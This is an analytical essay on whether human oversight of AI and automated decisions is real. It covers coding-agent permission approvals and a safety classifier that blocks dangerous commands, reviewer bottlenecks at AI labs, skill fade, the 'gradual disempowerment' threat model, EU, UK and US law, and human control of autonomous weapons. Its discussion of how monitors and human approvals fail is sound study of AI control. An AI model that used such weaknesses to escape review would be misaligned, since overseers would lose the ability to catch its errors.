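By the time a pull request reaches a reviewer, a coding agent may have run hundreds of commands on the programmer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

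Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user interrupts. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were supervising the agent differently, and not necessarily less. They had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

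That is plausible, but not every interruption catches a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who has approved every action in advance also has more reason to interrupt, because she can no longer stop the agent by refusing permission.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably safe. In a more informative experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent, and partway through the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per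 cent after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify making the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. Safe actions now go ahead without the user's approval. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Much like Bainbridge's operator when an alarm sounds, she then has to judge the work of an agent that has run into difficulty, perhaps without having followed what it did before.

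The company was testing its own product, and the result supported a change that also makes the product more convenient. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. They worked in a test environment where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs, and they might have been more careful on their own systems. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. Even so, step-by-step approval is hard to defend as a strong safeguard if people refuse only about one dangerous command in seven.

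People examined larger choices more closely. When the agent presented a plan, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. Some may just have wanted a different design, but they were still exercising judgement. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. A model classified the decisions from transcripts, so the figures are approximate.

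Execution decisions can be important. Suppose a bank manager asks an agent to build an online loan form and leaves the details to it. The agent makes a permanent address compulsory, and people in temporary housing can no longer apply. The manager made the plan, but a detail she never considered determined who could get a loan.

### Setting priorities for AI research

AI companies describe the same division of labour in their own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which covers figures Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that human code review had become the bottleneck inside the company, as Amdahl's law would predict. The 80 per cent is a share of code, so it does not measure who chose what to build or which results to believe.

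In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI said that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek notes that this measures how much work the company delegates to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

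OpenAI says that its staff still choose what to research and which results to follow up, and that they decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of agent use might suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

These statements describe who has formal authority. Whether people also have effective authority depends partly on how much time they have for each result. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. At an average of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, a researcher who only checked results would have about two and a half hours to review each day of agent work. That is often enough for a proper review, although an agent may produce far more in a day than a person does. Use also varies widely, and Fortune describes a few people who run many agents and a majority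 who use them sparingly and hesitantly.

The Decoder summarises a scenario from Anthropic's June report in which people still direct the work, but companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In an eight-hour day, each person would have less than five minutes for every full day of human-equivalent work at the lower figure, and about 29 seconds at the higher one.

With faster tools, a person could still choose the research topics, but she could no longer read most of the results. She would have to choose among the few that another program had selected and summarised for her. If that program left out a failed safety test, the decision to deploy would be hers only formally. Yudkowsky raised this worry earlier about a tool's report, and here it applies to thousands of reports at once.

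### Skills that fade

Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The best-known recent evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after they began using it routinely. According to Sánchez, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before and 22.4 per cent after.

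Sánchez calls this result a "signal", his label for findings from a single study or from designs that other factors could easily distort. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients healthier. If doctors preferred to use AI for the patients they thought most at risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

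Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to a system that highlights suspicious areas, and so paid less attention when it was switched off. That habit could wear off after a week of practice, whereas lost skill might take months to rebuild. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it.

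The decline also has to be weighed against the tool's benefit. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in one with 685 patients and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in one with 1,058. If AI adds between 9 and 14 percentage points when it is on, and reliance on it takes away 6 points when it is off, a hospital would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 30 to 40 per cent of its examinations.

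This rough calculation combines results from different doctors and patients. It also assumes that lost skill does no harm while the AI is on, which would be wrong if doctors got worse at spotting the adenomas the software misses.

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Straits Times notes that they encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators either take manual control for a short period in each shift or practice on a simulator. But simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted training to teach general strategies as well. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

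Practice also matters for people who set goals. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, users who appeared to be novices at the task achieved verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, while those rated intermediate or better did so in 28 to 33 per cent. The useful expertise was in the subject of the task, not necessarily in programming. An accountant who knows which figures must match can direct an agent well, but she probably learned that by doing accounts herself. A firm that gives all its routine accounts to agents will need another way to train her successor.

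### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
2. AI will gradually become a cheaper or better substitute for people in many of these roles.
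3. Competition will push companies and governments to use the substitute, even if nobody wants the overall result.
4. As institutions come to need people less, strikes, purchases and votes will have less influence on them.
5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others. For example, a company that needs few workers could use its wealth to lobby against laws that protect them.
6. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

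Kulveit and colleagues consider this a possible existential catastrophe. They argue that it could happen without any single transformative advance in AI, and that preventing it would take regulation, international coordination and much more research.

The link between usefulness and influence is open to dispute. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians compete for their votes. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers. Oil-producing countries are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people. Some are autocracies that buy off the public, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government's income depends less on its citizens' work. The comparison is limited, though, because Norway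 still needs teachers, soldiers and officials.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A pause or plateau would give governments time to respond, and the second premise might fail if AI remained poor at important kinds of work. But the argument doesn't depend on smooth progress. If AI were already good enough to replace most office workers, companies could keep replacing them for years after the technology stopped improving.

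Governments could also share out the wealth that AI creates. This would deal with the danger described in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities. It would do less to protect people's influence, because someone who lives on a government payment depends on whoever sets its level and can't threaten to strike.

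The claim that the loss would be permanent needs the most support. The company that He and colleagues studied could bring back human review next week if it accepted slower output. A bank that had not trained a loan officer for twenty years would find this much harder, and a country whose rivals had automated their armies might not dare to try. The argument is strongest for changes that are easy to reverse now but will not be later. The software study is evidence that a push for output can weaken human review inside one company, but not that the same will happen across whole societies.

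### Time for harder judgements

Faster tools can also give people more time for the decisions that most need a person. In the earlier example, the employer used the tool to raise the volume from 40 cases to 200. If the employer had kept the volume at 40 and the tool could have reliably settled the 20 simplest cases, the reviewer would have had 24 minutes instead of 12 for each of the other 20.

Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 participants, in which AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent compared with the standard arrangement of two people reading each scan. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76), so the lighter workload did not seem to leave more cancers undetected.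 The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. A hospital could respond to the lighter workload by employing fewer radiologists, in which case nobody would have more time for difficult scans.

The experiments with pilots that Bainbridge reviews had mixed results. In one, pilots with an autopilot reported planning in more depth during an aircraft emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to control the plane from moment to moment. But in abnormal weather they reported planning in less depth, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the conditions. In another experiment, computer assistance made overall performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions.

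More work may also fill the saved time. The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study of a US technology company in which a surge in productivity from generative AI came with mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decision-making. An employer that wants better judgement from its staff therefore has to limit how many cases it gives them, and a target that counts only finished cases rewards managers for assigning more.

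## What the law counts as a human decision

Employers may also have a legal reason to keep people involved. In the European Union, Britain and California, an organisation's duties can depend on whether a person or a program made a decision, so courts and regulators have to work out when software has only given advice.

In a hypothetical test case, a warehouse company buys software that rates its workers. The software sends a manager a report that describes a packer as a persistent low performer and recommends dismissing him. The manager is free to refuse. She reads the report for 30 seconds, opens none of the records behind it and clicks to confirm the dismissal.

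### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
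- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects the rule with human dignity, which people also cite as a ground for a moral right to a human decision.

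Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but European regulators said in joint guidelines in 2018 that an organisation can't escape the rule by inventing a role for a person. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it takes place without human intervention. Read literally, that would mean a single click by a loan officer takes a refusal outside Article 22, a reading the 2018 guidelines reject. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* likewise warns businesses that routine approval of a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough.

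The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it unfavourable information about her. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

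If that was right, OQ could not get a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

The CJEU held that producing the score could itself be the decision (*To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). It found that "decision" was broad enough to cover calculating someone's chance of repaying, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The remaining condition, a significant effect on the person, was met because lenders drew strongly on the score. According to the German court, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also feared that a narrower reading would let companies avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

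The judgment comes close to recognising effective authority, since the bank's formal right to decide did not settle the matter. But the evidence was in effect that the bank's officers rarely overrode the score overall, which could mean either that they simply obeyed it or that they checked carefully and agreed with a reliable score. The phrase "draws strongly" suggests that the score would fall within Article 22 only if the officers simply obeyed it. A regulator would need to know how the officers reached their decisions, as well as how often they overrode the score.

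The reasoning about avoidance also concerned three parties: an applicant, an agency and a bank. A bank that calculates its own scores makes the formal decision and has the information about how the software works, so the same gap does not arise. It is less clear how far the judgment applies to such a bank.

### What the person is entitled to know

People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The CJEU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, but explaining how far different personal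 data would have changed the result might be.

A bank could tell a refused applicant, for example, that she would have scored above 600 with one missed payment instead of three. If she had in fact missed only one, she would know which record to contest. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

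The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a draft law dated 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Among other changes, the draft would have let organisations use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions. It later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the change. In mid-October, Rijo (2026) still described Article 22 as the current rule in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

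### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems that advise people as well as those that decide alone. It lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and evaluating workers. A system can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

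- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor its operation
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

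These duties address several causes of poor review, but Article 14 sets no minimum for the correct override rate. A supplier could provide all five abilities and still sell a system whose reviewers miss most of its errors. Awareness of automation bias also gives only limited protection, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. The exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system qualifies if it does at least one of the following:

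1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
2. It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a report.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
4. It prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

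A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health or performance at work. A system that produces credit scores or rates workers' productivity therefore stays high-risk, even if the supplier calls its output advice.

The exemption for preparatory work is harder to apply, because even if software only summarises a loan file and doesn't evaluate the applicant, what it leaves out could determine whether she gets the loan. The supplier makes the first assessment of whether its own system is exempt, and must document that assessment.

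None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The EU postponed them in a law known as the AI Omnibus. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators provisionally agreed on it in May 2026. The law entered into force in July. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

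### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Under the amended *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

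The British rules are more permissive for decisions that count as automated. Most such decisions are lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

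*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, gives the fullest official account of what a reviewer has to do. The reviewer should assess the decision in time to affect the outcome, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. Reviewers need enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Someone who only designed the system or typed in the data does not count. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

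The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late. If a human resources manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue a warning, her involvement is meaningful. This is an easy case because she can check the times and ask the employee why he was late. A prediction that he will be unproductive next year would be much harder to check.

The draft guidance also says that occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. In the earlier example of a reviewer with 200 cases a day, an employer that wanted to call every decision human would have a reason to make her skim them all, even if she would catch more errors by studying the riskiest 40. Under the British rules, the employer can usually do better by having her study those 40, treating the other 160 as automated, and providing the safeguards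 for them.

### Corroboration in California

California's Senate Bill 947, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is narrower than a bill he vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors.

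The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer can't use the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

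The employer must then give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about him that the system used. National Law Review's *When the Productivity Monitor Becomes the Boss*, which discusses tools that monitor employees' computers, notes that the law can cover software that merely assists a manager. But the statute does not define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts litigation over the term.

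California's rule has an advantage over a test of human involvement because it requires evidence for the result. A manager who sincerely agrees with the software but has no other evidence does not satisfy the rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026) that rubber-stamping will not be enough.

The evidence can come from the same data that the system used, so it may contain the same errors. Suppose a faulty scanner records only 300 of the 500 parcels the packer handled. The software rates him as slow, and the manager compares its report with the scanner's log. The numbers match, so she may think she has corroborated the report, although the faulty scanner made both wrong. Talking to his supervisor could expose the fault. An earlier version of the bill would have required an independent investigation, according to an analysis by the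 California Legislature, but the final text does not.

### Software that a clinician can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, excludes certain software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

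1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, or supports them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on the software.

If a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and shows the doctor the patient's kidney results and the relevant guideline, she can check whether the guideline applies. If it shows her only the dose, she has to trust it. A heart-sound classifier like the one in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment would fail the first condition however well its output was explained.

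The FDA test depends on what the software enables a doctor to do, whether or not she does it. This makes sense for a regulator that has to classify software before anyone uses it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that a doctor facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency relaxed other parts of the guidance in January 2026, including for some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the four statutory conditions stayed the same.

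Another new Californian law, Assembly Bill 1979, prohibits hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. A clinic that told its doctors to follow every recommendation a program made could breach this law even if the program passed the FDA test.

### The 30-second dismissal

The FDA test does not apply to the packer's dismissal, but the others could, depending on where he works. The table assumes all the laws are in effect.

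| Law | Main question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did a person take a real part in the decision? | Probably not, so the dismissal is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Did an outside company's rating largely determine the result? | Possibly, if managers nearly always follow the ratings |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Was her involvement meaningful? | Probably not, so he must have the safeguards |
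| EU AI Act | Could people oversee the system effectively? | High-risk, but 30 seconds alone does not prove a breach |
| California SB 947 | Did anything else support the result? | No, so the dismissal is unlawful |

None of these laws sets a minimum time for review, but the time spent is evidence of what the manager could have considered. Thirty seconds could be enough if she had spent the previous week investigating the packer's work and the report only confirmed what she had found, while even an hour could be too little if company policy required her to accept every recommendation. In this case she saw only the report, so she could hardly have noticed that a scanner was broken.

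Her workload would also be evidence. If the company sent her 200 reports a day, it would struggle to argue that it had given her the support Article 26 requires. The company could more plausibly blame her if she had only one report that day and ignored the records. The supplier's compliance with Article 14 would also be in question, particularly if the screen made the records hard to find.

The packer may be better off if a court finds that his dismissal was automated, because in Britain the special rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision apply only to automated decisions. If the company can show that the manager's 30-second review was meaningful, the packer loses those rights, although ordinary employment law still applies. An employer can therefore gain by calling a decision human, even if its reviewer added nothing. The AI Act reduces this incentive,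 because its duties apply to listed uses whether or not a person takes the final step.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued that laws of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that required human oversight. Some restricted solely automated decisions, while others required officials to keep their discretion or provide meaningful human input. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems and to blame front-line staff when the systems fail.

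*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how a person's involvement can help justify a disputed tool. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company that made it kept its method secret. The court said the score could not be the deciding factor and required that judges receive written warnings about its limits. These rules protect defendants only if judges can tell when a score is misleading, which is difficult if they can't see how the program produced it.

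Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. If a welfare office wanted caseworkers to check fraud alerts, for instance, it might have to plant false alerts in a trial and measure how many the caseworkers rejected.

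This would address a weakness in most of the legal tests, which require someone to be able to correct errors but don't require evidence that she does. It would also put the burden of proof on the organisation that benefits from the system. But a trial takes time, and caseworkers may be more careful when they know someone is watching. Agencies also rarely have to prove that their existing human decisions are accurate. If only the algorithm has to pass a test, an office might keep a worse process simply because it is older. A fair trial would compare the proposed arrangement with the current one.

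Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a duty to review is useful even when the reviewer misses errors, because it requires the organisation to name someone, keep records and give the affected person something to appeal against. If the warehouse's log shows that the manager spent 30 seconds on the report and opened none of the supporting records, the packer's lawyer has evidence that would not exist if the software had sent the dismissal itself. California's law strengthens this argument, because once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

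The reply works only if someone sees the log. California requires notice only when the employer relied primarily on the system, so the packer may never learn that software was involved. An employer that wrongly believes it relied mainly on its managers will not send one. A record of clicks is also poor evidence of whether a reviewer catches errors. Green's test before adoption is compatible with a duty to keep records afterwards, and each provides information the other lacks.

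### What regulators have enforced

The clearest example of enforcement comes from the Netherlands. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated the accounts of those whose ratings stayed low. The fine was almost 2 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the company has appealed. The investigation followed complaints from 171 people, according to National Law Review, which doesn't name the company but is evidently describing the same case.

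This shows that Article 22 can lead to a very large penalty. But the authority found that no human assessment took place, so it did not have to decide how much review is enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already come closer to that question in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and dismissed. The court found too little evidence that Uber's staff had played more than a symbolic part, and Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The case supports the argument that review duties give people grounds for appeal, since Uber had to defend the quality of its review.

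In Britain, there is more evidence of poor compliance than of punishment. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the regulator also spoke to 30 employers about recruitment, and that many were probably making solely automated decisions. The regulator concluded that employers needed more safeguards than they seemed to have. Rejected applicants may therefore have had rights that nobody told them about.

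Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened legal action. The complaints were not specifically about automated decisions, but a right to contest such decisions protects people less if the regulator does not pursue complaints. The ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

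Neither the AI Act's oversight duties nor California's new law has been enforced yet, because neither is in effect. Article 14 of the AI Act lists what reviewers must be able to do, and the Act provides for fines. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, therefore goes too far in complaining that nobody explains exactly how companies should provide this oversight or how authorities will enforce it. But an inspector could easily confirm that a screen has an override button, and would find it much harder to establish whether the reviewer has the time and knowledge to press it when she should.

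California's basic penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes a manager two hours and costs the employer $120, an employer that cared only about money and faced only this penalty would skip the check unless it thought the chance of a penalty was above 24 per cent. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also go to court to seek punitive damages and legal fees, which raises the possible cost. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version of the bill would have let workers sue for damages themselves. Legislators removed that provision, so whether employers take the duty seriously will depend largely on how many cases public officials bring.

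## Human control over the use of force

None of those laws would protect someone whom software wrongly identifies as a military target. The EU AI Act exempts systems that armed forces use only for military purposes. International humanitarian law, which sets the main rules on attacks, requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. It has no specific rule on whether a machine may select the target.

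The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. By 2014, the phrase was central to UN discussions, according to *Human-controllable AI* by Liu and Xu (2025). Liu and Xu add that it still has no agreed definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely. They started from a theory of moral responsibility which holds that people control an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a man with a phobia of open spaces may see a good reason to go outside and help somebody, yet stay indoors. His mind causes the behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't respond to his reasons. From this theory they derived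 two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

The first is tracking, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If children are near a target, the commander has a reason to call off the attack. A system that tracks her reasons would detect the children wherever they were standing and hold fire. A system can have a good record without tracking the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, which worked well until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

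The second is tracing, which means that outcomes lead back to at least one person who understood, or could have understood, both what the system might do and that others could rightly hold her responsible for it. This understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

The same person must understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the army's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then has both kinds of understanding, which leaves a version of the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

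An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon on a town may have full control of it, which is why a court could convict her.

### A button-presser and a commander

Suppose a soldier has to press a button whenever a light comes on, and the button fires at whatever the software has selected. He is in the loop, but the light comes on and he presses the button even when the software has selected an ambulance, so the system fails the tracking condition. If he also doesn't know how the software selects targets, and no one else both knows this and feels responsible, it fails the tracing condition too. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly says that having an operator "in the kill chain" is too loose a test of control.

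Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to attack enemy warships in an area of open sea. She has checked that the area has no civilian shipping, limited the weapon to four attacks, and set it to deactivate after two hours. She will not approve the individual attacks, but she might still meet both conditions, because her reasons for attacking apply throughout the area, and she understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it.

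The limits matter because her information goes out of date. If a civilian vessel enters the area once every 50 hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 4 per cent within two hours and about 62 per cent within two days.

Scholars disagree about whether this is enough. Peter Asaro argues that a person must make a decision close to the time of each attack. Roorda thinks that following NATO's existing targeting procedures before the launch would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't have to be close in time or space, but they doubt that commanders are ready for it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, whose list of what a general would need to assess beforehand includes the weapon's accuracy, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether her staff could switch it off immediately.

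### Seconds to stop a missile

A missile that appears over the horizon 15 kilometres from a warship and flies at 300 metres per second will arrive in 50 seconds. At three times that speed, it will arrive in about 17. If several came at once, an officer who had to approve every shot would probably lose the ship.

So people make the important choices earlier, when they decide whether to switch the defences to automatic and what counts as a threat. At sea this can satisfy both conditions, since very few harmless objects fly towards a warship at that speed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars, which may stay under control if they have separate lanes and never meet a cyclist, and simplifying the surroundings in this way can be easier than improving the machine.

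In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. A 2005 US Defense Science Board report found that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The sky was full of allied aircraft, but the system's settings did not reliably distinguish friend from enemy. The crews could intervene, but this gave little protection because they had seconds to decide and relied mostly on the system's own display.

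### More targets than officers can examine

Targeting aids are advisers, since they recommend targets and leave the attack to people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines satellite images, radar, intercepted calls and social media posts, then ranks possible courses of action. The paper lists worries about such systems, including automation bias and a loss of meaningful control, but argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. The risk with a targeting aid is that it produces recommendations faster than anyone can check them, while the speed of an incoming missile is not a problem for it.

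Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the best-known example. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that one system had produced 100 targets a day, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published an investigation of another system, Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

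The Israeli military disputed this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

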